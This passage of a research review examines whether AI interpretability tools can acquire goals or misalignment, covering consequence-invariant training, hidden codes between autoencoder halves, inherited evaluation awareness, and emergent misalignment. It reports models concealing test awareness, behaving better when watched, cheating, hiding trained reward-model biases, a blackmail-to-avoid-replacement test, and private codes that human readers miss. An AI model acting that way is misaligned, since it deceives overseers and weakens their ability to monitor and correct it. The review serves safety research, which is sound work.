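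*Underspecification of Oracle AI* proposes building "consequence-blind" predictors, which don't consider the effects of a prediction when choosing it. Such a predictor treats the rest of the world as fixed, so it has only one valid answer. Ordinary scoring doesn't guarantee this. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when a prediction can influence the outcome, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes.

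In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) suggest a way around the problem. During training, the predictor gets only hypothetical questions, such as how likely a failure would be if it answered 90%, and how likely if it answered 20%. It never chooses between the two answers, so training can't reward it for choosing the more convenient one. Getting accurate answers to these questions is still an open problem.

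Most interpreters avoid the gap because the correct answer exists before they produce any output. For example, an activation oracle names the tense of a verb in a sentence that has already been written, and the verbaliser of a natural language autoencoder can't change the activation it describes.

### Consequence-invariant training

Bengio and colleagues make the strongest case that a suitable objective can keep goals out. Their planned system, Scientist AI, is built around a Predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Training starts from random weights, which are very unlikely to contain a coherent goal. It aims at the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from neutral starting assumptions and a fixed body of data. These probabilities don't depend on what anyone wants to happen. The danger is that the Predictor picks up a goal partway through training.

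To prevent this, they require *consequence-invariant training*, in which the effects of deploying a model's outputs never influence which model is selected. This applies to the loss, the rule for updating the weights and the choice among *checkpoints*, the versions of a model saved during training. The Predictor can still learn about consequences. Training may penalise it for wrongly predicting what a published forecast would do to the stock market, but not for a crash that the forecast caused.

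Training must keep the model away from the world and also exclude its anticipated effects, as Bengio (2025) points out in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. If the loss included the errors that a model predicts it will make after deployment, the model could lower its loss with biased predictions that persuade engineers to give it more computing power, even if it had no contact with them during training.

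The formal definition of consequence-invariance uses relabelling. For example, if a fair coin will be tossed after deployment, we can swap heads and tails in every description of the future. The past stays the same, and the new future is exactly as likely as the old one. Consequence-invariant training has to treat a model and its relabelled version alike. Training that preferred one of two equally accurate models because deploying it makes heads more likely would break this rule, since swapping the labels would reverse the preference.

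This rules out many goals, but not all. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a point that moves left or right along a line, partly in response to the Predictor's forecasts. Left and right are equally likely at the start, so an invariant Predictor can't pull the point towards +5 from both sides, because swapping left and right would turn that into a pull towards −5. But a pull towards 0 looks the same after the swap, so the definition allows it. The definition also has no effect on anything the past already determines.

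### A bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues' main theorem concerns a Predictor behind a guardrail. The guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it would still raise those odds beyond a limit chosen by the designers. The theorem is

Probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

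If we generated a huge number of networks with random weights and sorted them into narrow bands by their loss, some fraction of the networks in each band would be dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction within any band.

For example, suppose that 2 in a million randomly drawn networks are dangerous in a high-loss band, and 5 in a million in a low-loss band. With only these two bands, R_shell is 5 in a million. If C_bad is 100, these rates are at most 200 and 500 in a million after training. The overall rate is then at most 500 in a million, or 0.05%, regardless of how the trained networks are divided between the bands.

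The result depends heavily on C_bad:

| C_bad | Upper limit on the probability, if R_shell is 5 in a million |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% |
| 100 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 5% |
| 200,000 | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 500% |

If C_bad is 200,000 or more, the bound is uninformative, since no probability can exceed 100%. The theorem only requires C_bad to be finite. With a limited number of bands, that is almost always true, because no fraction can grow beyond 100%. A very small R_shell doesn't help by itself, because training can then multiply the fraction by more before it reaches 100%. The safety case therefore depends on a separate, informal argument that C_bad is small.

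The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to occur by chance. In Bengio's example from the game of Go, if only 1 move in 100 is good at each of 100 turns, random play makes all the right moves with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues give a similar example in which the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users over 100 critical messages each, the Predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 messages in the same direction. If each error had a 1 in 100 chance and the errors were independent, the probability would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

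The paper presents this figure only as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent. That assumption would be wrong in the most worrying case, because a single internal aim could produce all 10,000 errors, just as a single aim produces 100 good moves in Go. How rare dangerous networks are would then depend on how rare that mechanism is.

On this argument, C_bad should be small because nothing in training guides it towards the dangerous networks. Programs learn to win at Go only because their training signal depends on which games they won. Consequence-invariant training can favour dangerous networks only by accident, when danger happens to correlate with something it does favour. If the reply about consequentialists is right, we should expect that correlation. If general planners are the easiest way to fit the data, and planners tend to be dangerous, training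 could make dangerous networks much more common without ever rewarding harm.

### Inner optimisers and other open problems

In response to worries about inner optimisers, Bengio and colleagues argue that a hidden optimiser would need the same coordinated errors as any other dangerous Predictor. Those errors also raise the loss if they involve enough safety questions, so the researchers require that safety questions make up at least some minimum share of training.

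This is a reasonable reply for harms that need many errors on questions like those in training. It is weaker for an optimiser that answers every training question honestly and waits. Such a network has the same loss as an honest one, so the loss doesn't select against it. The theorem limits the probability of getting such a network only if few random networks at that loss are optimisers of this kind and training doesn't make them more likely.

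Bengio and colleagues concede that neither C_bad nor R_shell can be calculated in practice. Researchers could train many networks and search for dangerous ones among those with the same loss. Finding many would show that R_shell is not small, but finding none wouldn't prove that it is. Researchers could also check whether anything that influences training, such as the size of the weight updates, predicts which networks are dangerous. If so, C_bad might be large. A simpler result, which doesn't use C_bad, shows that a Predictor with unlimited computing power approaches the Bayesian posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior is. That result doesn't cover Predictors whose training stops earlier, which includes all real ones.

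Others question whether a Predictor without goals would stay harmless in use. In an interview recorded in April 2026 for the podcast 80,000 Hours, the host suggested to Bengio that such a system is easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask how likely each possible action is to achieve some goal, then carry out the best one. Bengio agreed and said the next step is to build agents this way. The main risk is that a powerful enough search for actions will find cases where the Predictor is wrong. Bengio proposes having the system estimate how reliable each prediction is and reject questions it can't answer reliably. In a summary of the interview, Wiblin notes that critics also doubt whether the approach would be as technically solid in practice, and expect it to arrive too late to matter.

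The same conversion would work with an interpreter. A program could generate thousands of edits to a target network, use the interpreter to predict what each would do, and keep the one that best served some purpose. The whole system would then have a goal even if the interpreter had none.

### How well do real interpreters meet the conditions?

Probes, the Tracr decompiler and activation oracles all meet the main condition when they train on a fixed set of questions and answers, because the loss doesn't depend on how anyone uses their outputs.

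The other conditions are harder to meet. Bengio and colleagues require a loss that only the honest answer minimises, but an autoencoder can reach much the same reconstruction error with different descriptions. Bengio and colleagues also require safety questions in the training data. An oracle can train only on questions that somebody can answer, and few people can say whether a frontier model is concealing a plan. Autoencoders don't need labelled answers, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took about 95% of their training text from material like that used to pre-train language models, and only the rest from later training of Claude models. An interpreter could therefore be wrong about deceptive targets without raising its loss much.

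The theorem covers harms that take many coordinated errors or very large ones. But an interpreter's most important job might be to advise on whether a new model is safe to release, and one wrong verdict could be enough to cause harm. The theorem's reasoning hardly applies if auditors rely on a single summary. It applies better if they base the verdict on thousands of activations from many conversations, because the interpreter would have to be wrong consistently to mislead them.

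The largest gap is in the starting weights. R_shell describes the networks that training starts from. Bengio and colleagues don't start their Predictor from a pre-trained language model, but an oracle starts from one particular language model with a small set of new weights added. If that model is already dangerous in the relevant sense, almost every possible starting point for the oracle is too. R_shell is then close to 1, which makes the bound uninformative even if training adds no danger. Bengio and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a language model is fine-tuned with their objective and its safety and accuracy are compared with those from ordinary training.

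### A scorer that learns from what it scores

An autoencoder's verbaliser gets its reward from a reconstructor that is itself learning from the verbaliser's descriptions, rather than from a comparison with fixed answers. The verbaliser's current descriptions therefore affect the rewards it gets for later ones. This feedback happens during training rather than deployment, so it doesn't clearly break Bengio and colleagues' rule.

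Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit this feedback by treating the reconstructor as fixed when they calculate the verbaliser's reward at each step. The verbaliser gets credit for a description that the current reconstructor can use, but not for teaching the reconstructor something that will help later.

The two networks could still develop a private code without either one planning it. Suppose the verbaliser happens to use semicolons slightly more often when an activation is about medicine. The reconstructor learns to associate semicolons with medicine. Using them for medicine now improves reconstruction, so training strengthens the tendency. After many rounds, the verbaliser might use a semicolon to convey "medicine" to the reconstructor, and a human reader would miss it. This can happen even though no single training step rewards inventing a code.

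In early experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained without the warm start, and some runs began producing garbled text even though reconstruction kept improving. They added the warm start because of this.

They then tested later autoencoders for hidden codes by changing the wording of the descriptions without changing their meaning. If the networks were using a code based on punctuation or word choice, these changes should destroy it and make reconstruction much worse. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French each reduced the fraction of variance explained only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow as training went on.

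Two other changes did much more damage, and their effect may have grown late in training. One rewrote each description to make it coherent and removed contradictory claims, and the other cut it to two or three sentences. Both removed information as well as changing the wording, so a large drop would be expected whether or not there was a code.

These results are good evidence against codes in spelling, punctuation or order, but they can't rule out a code in the choice of facts. If a verbaliser mentioned a particular Korean king whenever the activation had some unrelated property, paraphrasing or translating the description would keep the mention of the king. The descriptions do contain false details that help reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims, removing false claims related to the text hurt reconstruction more than removing unrelated ones, although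 removing true claims hurt most. A code isn't needed to explain this, since naming the wrong source on Korean history still conveys that the text is about Korean history. To detect such a code, researchers would have to swap these details for equally plausible ones and check whether reconstruction worsens more than the change in meaning can explain.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that, with enough optimisation pressure, reinforcement learning would eventually produce hidden codes, though they haven't observed this in their runs with the warm start. The writing did get steadily worse over training. A code wouldn't make the verbaliser an agent, because the code's purpose would still be to reconstruct an activation. But it would stop people from reading the descriptions correctly, which would make any other problem harder to notice.

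### How the safeguard can lapse

Whether an objective that ignores consequences keeps goals out depends on how developers use the interpreter as well as on its loss. Suppose a team trains 16 versions of an interpreter on fixed data, gives each to auditors for a month and keeps the one whose reports they found most useful. The loss doesn't depend on the auditors' opinions, but the team has still selected a model by its effects. Bengio and colleagues explicitly forbid choosing checkpoints this way.

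Picking the best of 16 candidates once can make a rare trait at most 16 times as likely. If the team then trains 16 variants of the winner and repeats the process, the factors multiply, and after ten rounds the limit is 16¹⁰, or about a trillion. Real selection would be far less efficient, but it could favour explanations that please auditors, even if nobody intended it.

David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied a related effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced shift happens when a system changes its own future inputs. In their simple test, a learner can defect, which earns more reward now, or cooperate, which earns less now but more at the next step. A learner trained only on its immediate reward should always defect. But some learners cooperated when the researchers added population-based training, which trains several learners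 in parallel and regularly replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger ones. Each learner's own objective still counted only immediate reward, but the selection between learners compared results over a longer period, so it favored those that increased their own future rewards.

The researchers removed the effect in their tests by repeatedly moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner rarely faced the results of its own earlier choices. Developers could do something similar by testing each version of an interpreter only on targets that earlier versions had not influenced.

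Such influence would be hard to avoid if developers trained a target on an interpreter's verdicts. For example, they might penalise the target whenever the interpreter describes it as deceptive, then retrain the interpreter on the new target. The interpreter's outputs would then have changed its own future inputs. If the developers kept the interpreters that scored best over several such rounds, they might favour those whose verdicts push targets towards activations that are easy to describe. The target could also learn to produce activations that the interpreter misreads, so the interpreter's descriptions could become more reassuring without the target becoming more honest.

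Recommendation systems face a similar incentive. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied systems trained for long-term engagement, which can increase engagement by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. In simulations, restricting the systems to preference shifts the researchers considered safe avoided this manipulation and still kept users engaged.

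Retraining an interpreter on a changed target can be harmless. Bengio and colleagues allow a later dataset to include the observed consequences of past predictions, as long as they are recorded like any other facts and don't affect which model is selected. Retraining becomes a problem when the interpreter gets credit across rounds for how its verdicts changed the target.

### Interpreters that choose their own experiments

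The most direct way to lose the safeguard is to reward an interpreter for the results of a whole investigation. Haklay and colleagues tested an agent that chose its own experiments, but it was following a prompt, and they didn't train it on its results. If developers rewarded such an agent for reaching the right conclusion, training would reinforce every earlier choice that helped, including which activations to collect and which parts of the target to change. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with the target as the environment. The agent's objective would still be a correct explanation, but training would now give it practice in acting to bring about a later result.

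Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition pushes developers to turn tools into agents. A system that acts by itself is faster than one that waits for a person to approve each step. It can also learn more efficiently, because it can choose which data to collect and where to spend its computing power instead of using only what it is given.

This argument has some force in interpretability. Suppose an activation could equally well mean that the target is planning a rhyme or that it is recalling a familiar poem. Fornasiere and colleagues say that Scientist AI would remain uncertain between two such theories and average their predictions, with no drive to run an experiment to decide between them. A researcher would want to edit the activation and see what the target writes. Critics of Scientist AI argue more generally that passive data often can't distinguish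 a cause from something that merely accompanies it.

But people can choose the experiments, or a program can follow a written procedure, instead of a network trained on the results. The interpreter then only predicts each outcome. Bengio and colleagues allow tools on similar terms. A tool may help answer the current question, and its result may enter the Predictor as information. If a learned component chooses the tools, its training should reward more accurate predictions, not effects on the world. They accept that their guarantees no longer apply once the Predictor itself trains on feedback from its own interactions.

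An interpreter's accuracy can depend on its effects on the target. For example, an investigator allowed to edit the target's weights could make a wrong explanation correct by changing the target to match it. Developers can prevent this by having the investigator experiment on a temporary copy and scoring its explanation against the untouched original. The investigator could still learn to plan its experiments, but it would gain nothing from making the copy match its explanation.

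## What does an interpreter inherit from the language model it is built from?

Oracles and verbalisers inherit from their language model facts about AI companies, some situational awareness, and *personas*, which are characters with typical traits and aims that the model can enact. Interpretive training might remove these, hide them or leave them unchanged, and its objective can't affect whatever the training leaves unchanged.

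### The parts of situational awareness

Situational awareness has at least four parts: knowing facts about AI systems, knowing which system one is, recognizing one's present circumstances, and acting on this information. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that combines them. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a company whose X100 models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. The documents supplied the facts, and a system prompt identified the model as an X100. The model then had to judge whether each prompt was a test and write the symbol if so.

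The model wrote § on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and on 14.8% of ordinary user conversations. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it wrote § only 5% of the time, but 94.3% when the system prompt also stated that the model was under evaluation. So a model can have learned the facts and its own identity and still fail to detect its circumstances.

The Tracr decompiler has no source for any of this, since weight matrices and RASP code contain no information about people, companies or tests. At most, it might respond differently to weights that don't resemble its training data, but that wouldn't show that it knew somebody had deployed it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found a similar problem with language models, which can look more self-aware than they are. Earlier work had shown that models sometimes notice when researchers add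 a concept to their activations. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept, and four open models often reported tampering there too. The models seemed to detect that something was unusual, rather than that someone had altered their activations.

The verbaliser's prompt describes it as a "meticulous AI researcher conducting an important investigation" into a language model's activation vectors, and instructs it to describe a vector in four or five snippets of text. This describes the task fairly accurately, and Claude's existing knowledge could fill in much of the rest, such as who runs such investigations and why.

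| Part | Tracr decompiler | Verbaliser built from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about AI systems | None in its data | Whatever Claude has learned |
| Which system it is | Nothing to learn it from | What Claude knows about itself, though the prompt gives it the role of a researcher |
| Present circumstances | At most, whether the weights look unusual | The task, from the prompt, and perhaps the source of the activation |
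| Acting on these | Can only write lines of code | Can write any description |

The prompt may matter less than it appears to. It is the same for every activation, so it can't help the verbaliser distinguish one case from another, and after enough training it may only signal the verbaliser to start describing. But the activations do vary, and a verbaliser could in principle use them to distinguish training from real use, which a deceptively aligned system would need to do. Claude's verbalisers trained mostly on activations from ordinary text, while auditors use them on conversations with an AI under examination. This difference is smaller for the open models, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used chat data for half of the activations in reinforcement learning.

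### How much there is to inherit

OpenAI notes that more capable language models appear to be more situationally aware. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests of two successive Claude models by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted less often, at a rate of 2.3% compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A model may therefore recognise a test without mentioning it.

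The distinction also appears in activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six models to separate benchmark questions from real user prompts. Given one of each, every model's best probe would score the benchmark question higher more than 70% of the time. But the benchmark questions were maths problems and factual questions, which also differ from ordinary conversation in other ways.

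OpenAI researchers compared how six of the company's models behaved in a safety test and in similar real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. They behaved worse in the test, which measured whether they respected warnings. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed its purpose, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions. How a model acts when it recognizes a test thus depends on what it thinks the tester wants.

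The newest Claude models seem to act more on their awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) quotes an internal audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which 43% of transcripts showed test awareness connected to a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how these choices changed the model's behaviour.

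In a small experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) put Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, in an environment that tempted it to cheat. Adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the results as very tentative. As recently as June, Anthropic described the effects of evaluation awareness on Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour as modest.

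These studies tested ordinary language models, not interpreters, but they indicate what an interpreter starts training with. They also indicate that what it inherits grows with each generation if developers keep building interpreters from copies of their targets.

### Does interpretive training remove it?

Donnelly and colleagues' model shows that training can suppress the signs of a model's awareness without removing it. After fine-tuning on the invented documents, the model reasoned at length about whether it was being tested. The researchers had another model edit this out, then trained their model to prefer the edited versions. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual questions, the original Qwen model had remarked on the exam-like format in 43% of its responses. The finished model did so in 20%, but it wrote § in 99.9%. The result was less clear for suspicions about why someone had made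 a request. The original model had voiced these mainly on safety benchmarks, where the finished model seldom wrote §.

Interpretive training is even less likely to erase awareness, because it doesn't penalise awareness. If an oracle is built using LoRA, switching off the added weights restores the original model. Its knowledge is therefore intact, though the added weights may keep the oracle from using it.

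Long training on a narrow task can change which abilities a network uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on context prediction, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about activations. On one test, copies that had seen two or three million context-prediction examples ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding text. The original model answers questions very well, and the copies still answered questions on other tests, so the context-prediction training had overridden this ability without destroying it.

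The reconstruction loss also leaves much of a verbaliser's starting behaviour unchanged. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced the usual warm-start descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B with entirely implausible ones. After reinforcement learning, 99.3% of the verbaliser's statements were still implausible, with little loss of reconstruction accuracy. The autoencoders were more robust to other changes, such as adding irrelevant statements to the warm-start descriptions.

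The implausible statements presumably survived because they carried information that the reconstructor could use. Knowledge of AI laboratories isn't useful in this way in most descriptions. But if it doesn't affect a description, it doesn't lower the score either, so training puts little pressure on the interpreter to lose it.

### Reading a suspicion and having one

Since verbalisers can describe things a target doesn't mention, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They took 50 random tokens from each response, had the verbaliser describe the activation at each, and had an AI grader check the descriptions. If any of the 50 indicated that Claude believed it was in a test, they counted the transcript as showing test awareness.

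By this measure, Claude was aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, it never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports awareness rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the rule for counting transcripts. If each description has a probability *p* of being flagged and the 50 are independent, the probability of flagging the transcript is

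1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

This is about 5% when *p* is 0.1% and 26% when *p* is 0.6%, so a few mistaken descriptions could produce a high rate. But they would do so in real conversations too, and a rate below 1% there implies that *p* is less than about 0.02%. The gap between tests and real use is therefore better evidence than either rate alone.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried to directly change how much Claude suspected it was being tested. Adding a vector for "this is a test" to Claude's activations raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the vector lowered it. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic did not raise it on any of eleven evaluations. But the measure can miss a lot. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, it showed less awareness than Claude stated openly, apparently because few of the sampled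 tokens were near the relevant remarks.

A verbaliser can represent that the target suspects a test without representing anything about its own situation. Similarly, a teacher who reads a student's note saying "I think this is only a practice exam" learns what the student believes, but doesn't conclude that she is sitting an exam herself. Reconstruction rewards the verbaliser for conveying the target's suspicion, and having its own suspicion would not improve its score.

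This distinction is harder to maintain when the reader and the target share weights, because an inserted activation might steer the reader as well as inform it. The activation pattern for "this is a test" need not specify which network is being tested, so a copy of the target might treat it as information about the vector or as a conclusion about its own input. Singh and colleagues found that the models they tested couldn't reliably distinguish an inserted concept from one suggested by the prompt, which makes this confusion more plausible. But they didn't fine-tune those models for the task, and interpretive training may teach a network to distinguish them.

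The verbaliser's wording doesn't show whether it is describing the target's suspicion or expressing its own. One description from the blackmail test reads "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The "me" is presumably the target, but a verbaliser that had adopted the target's suspicion could write the same sentence and get the same score.

The suspicion might also come from the verbaliser alone. It is a copy of Claude and inherits its knowledge of safety tests, so it could identify one from the details in an activation even if the target hadn't. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites evidence that interpreters often answer from their own knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think a verbaliser is less prone to such inferences because it receives only a single activation. But they found that its descriptions can still confuse discussing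 an evaluation with being in one. The verbaliser flagged two of 50 internal coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations.

An interpreter that can recognise tests can't necessarily tell when another model has recognised one. Donnelly and colleagues built an activation oracle from the original Qwen model, gave it activations from their § model taken before the symbol appeared, and asked it whether the § model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. Given one response with the symbol and one without, the best version of the oracle ranked them correctly 63% of the time, as a median over four benchmarks. Guessing would get 50%, and the best result with the oracle's added weights switched off was 58%. The original model often remarks on exam-like questions, but this evidently didn't make the oracle built from it a good detector. Probes and the Jacobian lens weren't reliable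 either, so the activations may not have contained a clear answer at that point.

The same § model could help show whether an interpreter picks up suspicion from the model it reads. Researchers could fine-tune a copy of the § model into an oracle, then give the oracle activations from an ordinary model, some from when that model suspects a test and some from when it doesn't. If the oracle wrote § in its answers mainly in the first case, it would have taken on the suspicion as its own. Researchers would first have to confirm that the oracle still writes § when it gets an obvious test question as text.

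### An interpreter built from a misaligned model

An interpreter may inherit a model's knowledge without all the habits of the model's usual persona. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the verbaliser's descriptions conveyed a writer's age, native language and historical period, which they chose because developers have probably never trained the assistant persona to state them. The descriptions did convey them, but the result may not hold for information that the persona has been trained to conceal.

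The most direct evidence on concealment comes from the Claude Haiku 3.5 audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The target had learned about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all *reward models*, the models that grade AI answers during training. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate, and others were harmful, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of the preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

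Both halves of the autoencoder started as copies of this misaligned model, yet the verbaliser revealed what the model had learned to conceal. Its descriptions of activations from nine prompts, including a request for an omelette recipe, referred to biases in reward models and sometimes named the Oxford study. These references generally became more common as training went on, apart from an unexplained spike about halfway through.

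An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the target. To succeed, it had to find the common cause of the odd behaviour, not just list examples of it. In a typical success, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, read the verbaliser's descriptions of the response and found one that referred to this as a known bias of reward models. According to Anthropic, agents with the autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the target's training data, and agents with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

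A tendency toward concealment in the starting weights didn't stop the interpreter from revealing the secret, which is encouraging. The tendency may have made this happen less often, but the low success rate doesn't show that, because it could have other causes, such as the choice of layer. Explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the general idea behind them.

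The experiment is a weaker test of inherited motives than it seems. The target's hidden aim was to please whatever graded it. The reconstructor graded the verbaliser and gave higher scores to more informative descriptions, so a verbaliser that had fully inherited this aim would have had a reason to describe the activations well. A motive that conflicts with accurate description, such as wanting to protect the target from retraining, would be a much harder test. Anthropic also calls the audit a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

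It is also unclear how much starting from the misaligned model helped. An interpreter built from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would not have inherited the habit of concealment, but it could not have named the Oxford study, because it would never have encountered it. Comparing the two interpreters would show whether inheriting both the knowledge and the habit makes an interpreter better or worse overall.

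Some evidence suggests that an interpreter can uncover a secret it did not inherit. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalisers built from four ordinary models to twelve versions of those models that researchers had trained to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The verbalisers stated the hidden word at 14% to 27% of the positions they read. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* recovered the word for most of its secret-keeping models by describing how their activations differed from those of the original model. But these secrets are common words that any language model has learned, so naming them is easier than describing an unfamiliar plan. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* also found that further training on a secret-keeper's activations can leave an oracle with a blind spot for the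 secret.

Developers can control some of what an interpreter inherits by choosing which version of the model to copy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually start their verbalisers for frontier Claude models from a version saved after the first round of fine-tuning or early in reinforcement learning. Such a verbaliser has most of the target's knowledge but none of the aims the target picked up later. It would still inherit any aims the model already had at that point.

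## Can narrow training change an interpreter's motives as well as its skills?

An interpreter could acquire bad tendencies in training even if it starts from a well-behaved language model. Its training rewards good descriptions of activations, but fine-tuning on a narrow task sometimes changes how a language model behaves in general.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, which the team first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning to the user. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. In reply to ordinary questions, it also claimed that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave harmful advice. An AI judge rated 20%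 of its answers to eight selected questions as misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

*Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Its measured rate depends heavily on the questions asked. In the 2025 experiments, only 6% of answers to a set of 48 questions chosen in advance were misaligned.

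Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class about security. These models did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. The apparent intent behind the code therefore seems to matter more than the code itself, since secretly adding security flaws to someone's program suggests malice in a way that supplying them on request does not.

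Betley and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal. It is closer to a change of character than to a mesa-objective, and it gives a model no new ability to plan. But the models also became more willing to deceive, which would be a serious problem in an interpreter because an interpreter is useful only if it is honest.

### A character the model already knew

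The leading explanation is that training on bad data brings out a persona the model can already enact. Nadaf (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The model processed the same answer under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf found that much the same few directions mattered in all four subject areas tested, including code. These directions form a *subspace*, a small part of the 5,120-dimensional space of activations.

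Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad data while removing this subspace from its activations at every step:

*h*′ = *h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*

The columns of *U* are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace, and *UU*ᵀ*h* is the part of the activation *h* that lies in the subspace. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, subtracting *UU*ᵀ*h* from *h* leaves (0, 4).

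Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Removing the subspace throughout lowered the rate to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Nadaf also added the persona's direction to the original model, which had never been trained on bad data. The rate rose from 0% to 45.4% as the strength increased, while adding a random direction had no effect.

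These experiments show that the subspace can cause broad misalignment, but they don't show exactly what a model loses when the subspace is removed. The model without the subspace also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, so it may have lost the ability to play any bad character. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. All the results come from one model with 14 billion weights.

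Another problem with applying the result to interpreters is that the comparison that makes honest training look safe may not hold for every model. When Nadaf fine-tuned this model on the original code data, it gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the same code for educational purposes. The code's apparent intent slightly changed the first training step in the expected direction, but this difference did not carry over to the model's answers.

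### Other explanations

On the persona account, training data are evidence about who is speaking, and fine-tuning adjusts the model's representation of the speaker to fit. On a rival account, broad misalignment is a by-product of weight changes that help with the narrow task but also affect unrelated behaviour, whatever the data imply about their author. Nadaf argues for the persona account but finds that most of the shift towards misaligned answers occurs under any fine-tuning, including on harmless data.

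In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's general ability to represent different characters. They had models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 personas. GPT-4o chose the ends of the scale 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Across four model families, the consistency of repeated answers fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code. Training on harmless data can therefore make a model much less stable.

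Other researchers have proposed that a broadly bad solution is easier to find in training than one confined to a single topic. The effect may not be general, however. Nadaf cites work by Schreiber and Goldstein finding that emergent misalignment largely fails to reproduce across models with public weights.

If broad changes come from the apparent intent behind the training data, honest interpretive training should be fairly safe. If they are a by-product of fine-tuning itself, honest data would not fully protect an interpreter, and developers would have to check for side effects whatever the data contain.

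### What interpretive training implies about the speaker

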